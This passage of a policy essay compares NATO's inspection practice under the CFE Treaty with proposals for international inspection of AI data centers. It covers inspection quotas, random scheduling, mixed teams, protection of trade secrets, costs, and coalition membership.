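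The allies announced together that they would suspend the treaty, but their suspensions took effect on different dates. Bulgaria's took effect on 7 November 2023 and Spain's around October 2024. Outside NATO, Belarus suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023 and towards all other parties in June 2024. Kazakhstan suspended it in December 2025. NATO lists Armenia and Azerbaijan among the states that have suspended the treaty, but the Dutch Treaty Database shows no notice from either, or from Ukraine. Because all 22 allies in the treaty have suspended it, NATO has no CFE quota left to divide.

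Several allies said they had chosen suspension over withdrawal so that they could return later. To do so, they would need people who still knew how to inspect. The NATO School in Oberammergau still teaches courses related to the treaty, and most of its arms control courses are open to partner countries.

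## Would states inspecting AI data centers together face the same problem?

No state yet inspects another's AI data centers under an international agreement. Some governments have called for international checks on AI, and researchers have published detailed proposals, including a full draft treaty. The proposals contain far more detail on what inspectors would look for than on who would send them.

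### Who would inspect

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. However, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

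The United States relies on its AI companies to regulate themselves. In September, six of them signed a commitment with the White House that centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But auditors hired by the companies do not give other states a way to check on the United States.

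The draft treaty is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a group of states that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the records and coordinate inspections. It would have its own staff, but the draft relies heavily on national inspectors, especially American and Chinese ones. The "coalition" in the body's name means all the member states, including those under inspection, whereas an inspecting coalition like NATO's would be a smaller group of states that pool their rights to inspect.

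Other researchers leave the choice of inspector open. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable. It describes one option similar to NATO's teams, in which states send groups of experts to inspect one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force already do for rules against money laundering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says the verifier could be a government body or a third party.

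*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company governance. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) consider what the two countries could verify together and conclude that arrangements acceptable to both still need research and testing.

Scher and colleagues take their precedents mainly from nuclear and chemical arms control. The comparisons with NATO below, and the lessons drawn from them, are inferences.

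### What inspectors would check

A CFE inspector could settle most questions by counting vehicles. Data center inspectors would have to do more than count chips, because the same chips can run an existing chatbot or train a new model. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as independently confirming how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developers tested it properly.

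Scher and colleagues' draft would require states to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would register its clusters within 120 days, listing the chips' type, number and location, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days, whereas CFE members exchanged their data once a year.

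The draft's main limits apply to training, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would then check that the code used only approved techniques, and inspectors from either country could withhold approval. A CFE inspector, by contrast, could record a disagreement but could not stop a regiment from doing anything.

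The table sets the main checks in the AI proposals beside their nearest equivalents under the CFE Treaty.

| Claim to verify | How inspectors could check it | Nearest CFE equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The site holds the chips in the register | Count chips and compare serial numbers and connections | Counting weapons at a declared site |
| The chips did the work the operator declared | Measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work | None |
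| A training run stayed within the limits | Review the code, data and amount of computation | None |
| There are no large undeclared clusters | Use intelligence, sales records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections | Challenge inspection of a specified area |

To check the declared work, Baker and colleagues explain, inspectors can estimate how much computing the chips did, for example from power meters, and compare it with the total the operator declared. If the meters show a month at full load but the declared jobs would take only three weeks, the operator has to explain the remaining week. Inspectors can also rerun some of the jobs to see whether the declarations are accurate. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until research on them advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need less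 preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

Occasional visits would be much less useful for data centers than they were for tanks, because a large cluster can finish a prohibited run quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s working on one job would take less than three hours. A team that came once a year could confirm that the chips were there and still miss a prohibited run from the week before. The draft therefore provides for continuous verification at declared sites, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors.

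### Scarce visits and popular hosts

If states had continuous access to declared data centers, they would have no quota of routine visits to divide, but they could still run short of inspectors. Harack and colleagues cite a study that found Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data center chips in 2023, and they consider frequent, full inspections of every chip infeasible. They would have inspectors check the hardware thoroughly at the start, check it again after maintenance or a challenge, and carry out random inspections.

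Challenge inspections of suspected sites would be scarce, like the arms inspections NATO allies shared through the VCC. The draft allows at most 20 a year in any one member's territory and reserves none for particular states. If each of the 21 countries behind the September statement wanted one in the United States in the same year, one would go without. The cap is also the same for every country, like the Vienna Document's limit of three inspections, so a state with two data centers could face as many challenge inspections as the United States.

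However, states could not simply race to use up the 20. Any member could request an inspection, but an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve it by consensus. The draft does not exclude either country from decisions about its own territory, so each could apparently block an inspection at home. Each could also block one in a third country, which no outside state could do under the CFE Treaty. An inspecting coalition would therefore have to agree on which requests both powers were most likely to approve, as well as on who would lead the inspections.

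Once the council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the team in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove racks of chips, but an operator could still delete records in minutes.

Demand for inspections would probably concentrate on even fewer countries than it did in Europe. Harack and colleagues write that AI data centers are "heavily concentrated in a few countries". NATO allies wanted to visit Russia most, but they also had reasons to inspect Poland or Hungary, whose tanks counted toward the Eastern total. An inspection in a country with few chips would reveal little about the largest training projects. Most coalition members would gain more from guest places on inspections of the main hosts, and from shared findings, than from the right to lead inspections elsewhere.

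This could change if developers learn to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Harack and colleagues assume this as a worst case. More countries would then matter, and the sites would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100s or equivalent chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

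### Expertise and private owners

NATO's armies already employed people who knew tanks, but AI expertise is harder to find in government. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies together have around 5,000 technical staff, and that a much smaller group is critical to the most advanced work. Many of the best-qualified inspectors would therefore come from the companies under inspection or their competitors.

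The gap in expertise between states would also be wider than it was among the allies. Like Luxembourg, a small state could train its inspectors abroad and place them on other states' teams, but it might have no one who could judge whether the team leader had understood the training code. The September signatories recognised part of this problem when they asked that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

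Under the CFE Treaty, a defence ministry could order its own regiment to admit inspectors. But most data centers belong to companies, and the draft lets them keep their property, so governments would need legal powers to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law granting such powers in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

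These precedents show that companies can work under permanent inspection. But a resident inspector at a power plant works for the country's own regulator, while an AI company might have to admit officials from a country where its main competitor is based. The machines would also hold its customers' data.

Harack and colleagues describe an indirect approach, in which an international body checks whether national regulators enforce the rules. They expect hosts to prefer this approach because it protects their secrets, but inspecting states to prefer checking compliance themselves. It would be hard to use in a country where companies regulate themselves.

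### A company's data center on foreign soil

Suppose an American company runs a data center in Norway. The closest CFE parallel is an American base in Germany, where the United States was the stationing state and an inspection counted against the American quota.

Scher and colleagues' draft would count such a visit differently, because its cap on challenge inspections applies to territory. An inspection of the American company's site would use up one of the 20 allowed in Norway each year. A company with data centers in five countries would come under five caps rather than one, and these would together allow up to 100 challenge inspections a year.

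The territorial rule is simpler and could allow more inspections of large companies. But inspectors interested in the American company could use up Norway's quota, leaving no inspections for Norwegian companies' sites. An AI agreement could prevent this by limiting inspections of foreign companies, as the CFE Treaty did for foreign forces. The limit could be based on each operator's share of the chips in the country.

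The host would also have more control over a company's data center than Germany had over an American base, because a company has security guards rather than an army. Harack and colleagues point out that even where a foreign state controls a facility, the host can restrict the people and equipment that reach it, and could seize it by force.

Remote access may bring in a third government. A tank needs a crew on the spot, but a customer in Japan could train a model on the American company's chips in Norway. The draft's research rules anticipate a similar case, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Inspectors might then need records from all three countries, and a liaison officer from the operator's home state, like those the United States sent to its bases, might not be enough.

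### What a mixed team could take home

How much a guest inspector could learn depends on the job. Harack and colleagues distinguish inspectors, who check the building and hardware, from assessors, who judge information such as code, data and models. An inspector walking through a data center would mostly see the layout, the equipment and how it is connected. Harack and colleagues think this is very unlikely to reveal highly sensitive information, especially if states keep military hardware elsewhere. Teams from several states could therefore inspect hardware together much as CFE teams did.

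Assessors are a greater risk because they might learn how a company builds its models, and the two sides can't erase that knowledge after an inspection the way they can wipe a computer's memory.

To limit the risk, Harack and colleagues suggest using a data center in a neutral country that both sides have checked and continue to monitor. Automated tests would run there first. If human judgement was still needed, an assessor would see only what the inspected state had agreed to show and would answer each question only yes or no. Afterwards, the assessor might have to agree not to work for any state or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. The neutral data center also has security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

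A mixed team of assessors would multiply the risk of leaks, because nine assessors from nine countries could take the same secret home to nine governments. Guests on CFE inspections could report home too, but seeing inside a tank shed did not help anyone build a better tank. An AI training method that a guest remembers could be useful to a competitor for years.

Scher and colleagues' draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from training facilities. A challenge inspection team needs the inspected state's approval, so the state could keep out a competitor's nationals. But the draft gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives. If France admitted a team, for example, both powers would get the results. France might worry about where its companies' secrets would end up, much as Russia worried about Open Skies images reaching Washington.

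Yes-or-no reports would protect secrets and keep much of the benefit of pooling. In the earlier example of ten allies and a hundred sites, each government needed to know only which sites had passed. But if a team reported a violation and its assessor could only answer "no", other governments would have little to judge the accusation by, and the host could easily deny it. In the dispute over Russia's site diagrams, by contrast, allied guests could describe what they had seen.

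### A standing inspectorate or coalition teams

The need for year-round monitoring is the best argument for a standing inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the closest model, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to IAEA figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. Rotating national teams would struggle to maintain such a system. A permanent staff would also apply the same methods everywhere and give small states access to experts they could not employ themselves. It could protect secrets better too, because all the inspectors would answer to one employer. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues.

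The main objection to a common inspection body is that powerful states would not rely on it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on verification based on their own analysis. The IAEA has depended on intelligence from its members, including on Iran and North Korea. NATO's experience supports the objection, because even the allies, who trusted one another far more than the United States and China do, rejected a common verification staff. Harack and colleagues add that an international institution has to be open enough for its members to trust it while still keeping their secrets.

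Trust is also the main advantage of coalition teams, because guest places let a government rely on what its own inspectors report, as they did under the CFE Treaty. A coalition could also start small, with the countries that signed the September statement practising on one another's data centers. They would not need to wait for a new UN body, and the United States and China could not veto their work.

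But the United States and China could refuse to let the coalition in, and practice inspections in Norway or Singapore would not show what was happening in their data centers. A host might also see a team from several competing countries as a cover for commercial spying. And a coalition would have to keep people on site all year, whereas a CFE team spent at most ten days in a country.

The two arrangements seem to suit different tasks. A permanent staff is better placed to keep the registers and monitor the cameras and seals, because continuity matters most there. Coalition teams make more sense for challenge inspections, because governments have to decide whether to believe an accusation. Scher and colleagues' draft combines a central body with national inspectors, but it gives the main national roles to the United States and China. Other states would have to negotiate for guest places on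 those teams, or for the right to lead some of the 20 challenge inspections.

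## How could a coalition divide and schedule data center inspections?

Suppose an AI agreement copies the CFE Treaty's later inspection rate, so a host accepts inspections of 15 percent of its declared sites each year. One host declares 80 data centers and therefore accepts 12 inspections a year. Six states, A to F, form a coalition and pool their rights to inspect this host, and no state outside the coalition wants to inspect it. States A to F have 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 and 0 declared data centers of their own, respectively.

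Inspectors could not police 80 data centers through twelve visits a year alone. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient starts with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

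The example therefore assumes that cameras and power meters monitor every site all year, and that the teams check whether the chips are real and the instruments are intact. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which studies 99 verification mechanisms in past arms control treaties, recommends the same order of priority.

### Dividing the twelve

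Under NATO's starting formula, State A would receive 60 percent of the inspections, or 7.2, and State F would receive none. If the agreement also copies the CFE Treaty's 50 percent rule, the host can refuse further inspections by A after six. The table shows two ways to divide the inspections within that cap, and what happens if F then trades its inspection to A for a place on A's teams.

| State | Declared sites | Proportional share | A capped at six, the rest divided by share | One each, the rest divided by share | After F trades with A |
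|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 7.2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 2.4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 4 | 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Giving each state one inspection first, as NATO did in 2007, leaves six to divide. The states' shares of those six are 3.6, 1.2, 0.6, 0.36, 0.24 and 0. Rounding these down gives A three inspections and B one. The last two go to A and C, which have the largest remainders.

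B could fairly complain that it has twice as many sites as C but the same number of inspections. Rounding can also cause a coalition member to lose an inspection when the total rises. If the host grew to 87 data centers, it would accept 13 inspections, and D would receive a second one. If it grew to 94, it would accept 14, and D would fall back to one. A list that fixes in advance who receives the thirteenth inspection and who receives the fourteenth would prevent this. NATO's step-chart may have worked similarly.

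F's trade puts A at the cap, so E could not make the same deal with A and would have to approach B or C. F could reasonably ask for places on two or three of A's inspections in return for one of its own, because A gains the choice of site and control of another team.

If the coalition counted sites, a small server room would count as much as a campus with 100,000 chips, so a state could earn inspections by splitting up its data centers. This problem mattered less for regiments. By contrast, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets the central body require members to move their chips into fewer places. The coalition could count computing capacity instead of sites, since the draft's register would list the type and number of chips.

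### Fixed slots or random dates

By 1995 the allies were planning inspections in 52 one-week blocks a year. In an interview in FAS's *Colonel Kenneth D. Guillory, U.S. Army*, the American commander says the allies first settled each ally's share of all inspections, then its share in each country. Each ally then proposed which country it would visit in which block, the VCC resolved conflicts, and finally the allies chose guest inspectors.

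The coalition could follow the same steps. With at most two teams in the host country at once, it could schedule up to 104 trips in 52 weekly blocks. It needs only 12, so it could easily stay within the limit, but it would have to decide how regular the visits should be.

| Timetable | What the host can work out | What the coalition must staff |
|---|---|---|
| The first week of every month | The week of every visit, after a few months | One team at a time, at even intervals |
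| One random week in each month | That no other team will come that month once one has arrived | One team at a time, at uneven intervals |
| A random week from the whole year for each inspection | Only how many visits remain | Often two teams in the same week, and long gaps |

With the third timetable, three or more teams would draw the same week about 7 percent of the time, and the coalition would then draw again. The longest gap between visits would average roughly twelve weeks, but the host would not know when it was in a long gap.

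Random dates need not make staffing much harder. The coalition can draw them in December and tell each state its own weeks, so A learns when its five teams must travel as early as it would under fixed slots. But one careless official could then leak a year of dates. A leak would do less damage if the coalition's staff held the full list and released each date six weeks ahead, but small states would have less time to find people. That may be a problem because good AI inspectors will often have other jobs.

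The best experimental evidence for random visits comes from fish markets. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, ran a randomized trial with the Chilean government during its September ban on selling hake. Officials visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at unpredictable times, and the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to check who still sold the fish. Unpredictable visits cut sales much more than predictable ones. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the routine sooner. They then hid the fish, or put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, before the ban.

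A government with an intelligence service has better ways to learn an inspection timetable than a fish vendor does, so a leak would matter more. *Short Notice Random Inspections* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency also investigated random timing, for reactors in Canada and a fuel plant in the United States, when its budget was not growing in real terms. Lu estimates in *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time* that the method could save significant inspection resources.

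Surprise visits would help most against operators that stage fake hardware. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. An operator that did not know which week inspectors would come would have to keep such replicas in place all year.

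Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced inspections, but they also ask the company to send an inventory, a rack map and the names of its representatives beforehand. Requesting this information would warn the site, so the coalition would do better to rely on a standing register like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster from an airport with international flights within 12 hours, which limits the warning a site gets while the team travels.

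Even when visits are random, the host can count them and know when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a contest in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits and the other side, which knows how many remain, chooses when to cheat. If the inspector commits to the best random strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as visits remain. In the example, the twelfth and last random visit would fall on average about four weeks before the end of the year, leaving the host free of inspections until January.

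The coalition could shorten that period by drawing dates for ten inspections and holding two in reserve. It could also use a reserved inspection at a site where the meters showed unexplained power use. Avellar and Grunewald recommend sending inspectors when remote monitoring finds an anomaly, as do Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The six states would need to agree in advance who leads these visits, perhaps by taking turns, because debating it at the time could delay the inspection and lose the advantage of surprise.

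Letting each state choose its own sites, as NATO did, could also lead to duplicate visits. If the six states chose independently and at random, there would be a 58 percent chance that at least two of the twelve visits went to the same data center. The coalition's staff could reduce repeats by drawing sites along with dates, but the draw should leave some chance of a second visit. Otherwise, the operator of a data center that had just been inspected would know that it would not be inspected again until January.

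In one respect, random dates are easier for data centers than they were under the CFE Treaty, because inspectors can count chips indoors at any hour. Guillory found CFE inspections very difficult after dark and expected winter weather to delay flights within Russia. But random dates also require the host to keep escorts ready all year. In 1992 the United States kept liaison teams on standby in several places, which Guillory called a waste of manpower. A host would probably ask for something in return for keeping escorts on standby.

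### Team leaders and guests

NATO made one state responsible for each team and let others supply guests. Suppose each team in the example has three inspectors from the leading state and two guests. The twelve inspections then have 24 guest places, an average of four for each state. With four places, D would lead one inspection and join four others. F could still see as many sites as D after its trade if it obtained five guest places.

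Research on past treaties offers mixed support for letting states lead inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international inspectorate, partly because states find large numbers of mutual inspections hard to coordinate. The VCC is a good counterexample, since it coordinated sixteen countries and later more. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) uses the same data and finds that states inspect one another under 53 percent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, but that institutional bodies conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications. The coalition might therefore have national teams make routine visits and a permanent body, if one existed, lead the visits that follow an accusation.

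Because guests could take AI secrets home with them, the coalition could let them check hardware but keep them away from code and models.

### What a report should contain

The six states need comparable reports if they are to rely on one another's inspections. A finding of no fake chips means little unless the team states how many chips it checked. If 2 percent of the chips at a site are fake, a random sample of 20 has a 33 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance.

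The AI proposals give inspectors largely similar tasks. In its *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has them count chips, look for tampering, audit security and set up cameras. Avellar and Grunewald would have them compare the serial numbers of a random sample with the records, test whether the equipment works and examine the stickers. Teams could record these results on a common form, along with how they drew the sample and which version of the register they used.

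The form should also require every team to record any area that escorts closed. In the 1992 dispute over Russia's site diagrams, French, German and British inspectors also raised the problem at the sites, but according to FAS, only the American teams formally declared "ambiguities", the treaty's term for recorded doubts about compliance. If all six coalition states had to record closed areas, a host would find it harder to present the problem as a quarrel with one of them.

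NATO's shared database and common training are good models for data center inspections, but the contents of an AI report would change much faster than those of an arms report. A tank count in 1995 looked much like one in 1992, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of six to 24 months and inspection procedures to need continuous revision. The coalition would need a small technical staff to set inspection standards, as the central body does in Scher and colleagues' draft, where member states carry out the inspections.

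### Who sees the raw data

The *Protocol on Inspection* lets CFE inspectors bring video cameras, dictaphones and laptops, and the allies shared their reports widely. A data center could not safely allow this. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, and are especially concerned about the theft of models, data and code.

One solution is to send the completed form to all six states but keep the evidence at the site. The photographs, full serial-number lists and meter readings would stay on a computer that the host and the leading state could open only together. If the host disputed a finding, specialists from the other coalition states could examine the evidence there.

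Scher and colleagues' draft supports part of this. It would keep data inside training facilities and require challenge inspectors to share only information relevant to the agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would go further by limiting what inspectors see. It suggests that they visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. That would protect trade secrets well, but in the example it might leave most of the 80 sites with no risk of a visit.

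The host could also refuse to unlock the evidence. The six states would need to agree beforehand to treat a refusal as a failed inspection, or the host would have a veto over every accusation. Technology may eventually reduce this problem. Harack and colleagues think that, with a serious effort, states could build verification hardware for data centers and a jointly checked facility for privacy-preserving computations within a few years. Members could then learn whether the declared work is consistent with the underlying records without seeing those records.

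### Who pays

Under the CFE rules, the inspecting state paid for travel and the host paid for the stay. For a data center inspection, those costs would be small compared with the inspectors' pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. If each state paid for its own teams, the poorer ones might send inspectors who could count racks but not tell whether they were fake.

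A common fund would avoid this, but the states would have to agree on contributions. Suppose each of the year's 12 inspections costs $300,000, for a total of $3.6 million. If each state pays for the inspections it leads, A owes $1.5 million and F owes $300,000. If they pay in proportion to their declared sites, A owes $2.16 million and F owes nothing. A would then pay 60 percent of the total but lead only five of the 12 inspections, and would probably want to lead more. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, fund the regular budget.

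The coalition could also hire auditors. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US export control agency already struggles to enforce its rules and that its requested 2027 budget of $450 million would not fully solve the problem. They therefore prefer methods in which private companies work with the agency, and suggest accredited auditors. Hired specialists could travel with every team, which would cost less than maintaining six national staffs. But a government would probably find a hired auditor less reassuring than its own guest inspector.

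When a data center is privately owned, an inspection that stops a rack of chips also costs the company money, because it interrupts service to paying customers. A regiment could lose a morning to an inspection without anyone needing to be compensated. The agreement would have to say whether the host country compensates the company.

### If the host refuses one member's inspectors

The *Protocol on Inspection* doesn't limit how many of another state's inspectors a country can reject, so under the same rule the host in the example could reject everyone on C's list. If C's two inspections then lapsed, the host would have cut the number of inspections it faces from 12 to ten.

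If the agreement also copied the CFE rule on mixed teams, C could send a team made up of inspectors from B and still be the leading state. This would not work under Scher and colleagues' draft for challenge inspections, which requires both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. An AI agreement could require each host to approve a minimum number of inspectors from every member, so that the host could reject a suspected spy without being able to exclude all of a country's inspectors.

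The other five states should also carry on with their visits. Open Skies members lost a year of quota flights in 2018 over one disputed flight, and a coalition that suspended all its inspections out of loyalty to C would reward the host. The coalition could instead protest jointly and keep to the timetable. If the agreement allowed it, the coalition could also refuse the host's inspectors access to its own sites.

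### If a member leaves

If B left both the coalition and the agreement, the other five could divide the inspections again by the same method. A would receive six, C and D two each, and E and F one each.

It would be harder if A left the coalition but remained in the agreement. A could then claim up to six inspections, one more than the coalition gave it, leaving six for the other five states, one fewer than before. They would not have to compete with A for these, because the host could refuse A a seventh. But A's visits would no longer be on their timetable, so A could inspect a data center they had just inspected, or arrive in a week when they already had two teams in the country.

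A would lose information by leaving. If four of the 80 data centers were in violation, twelve visits to different sites would have a 49 percent chance of including at least one of them, while six would have a 27 percent chance. A's departure would reduce the chance to 27 percent both for A and for the five remaining states, which gives both sides a reason to bargain before A goes. But if A had good satellites and little faith in the others' reports, it might still prefer the extra inspection.

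A departing state would also know the planned inspection dates, so the coalition would have to draw new ones at once. The old reports would still be in A's files. Scher and colleagues point to a common rule in intelligence sharing that a government needs the supplying agency's permission to pass on what it received. The coalition could adopt that rule at the start and make it binding on former members. Russia asked for similar guarantees about Open Skies images only after the United States had decided to leave, and did not get them.
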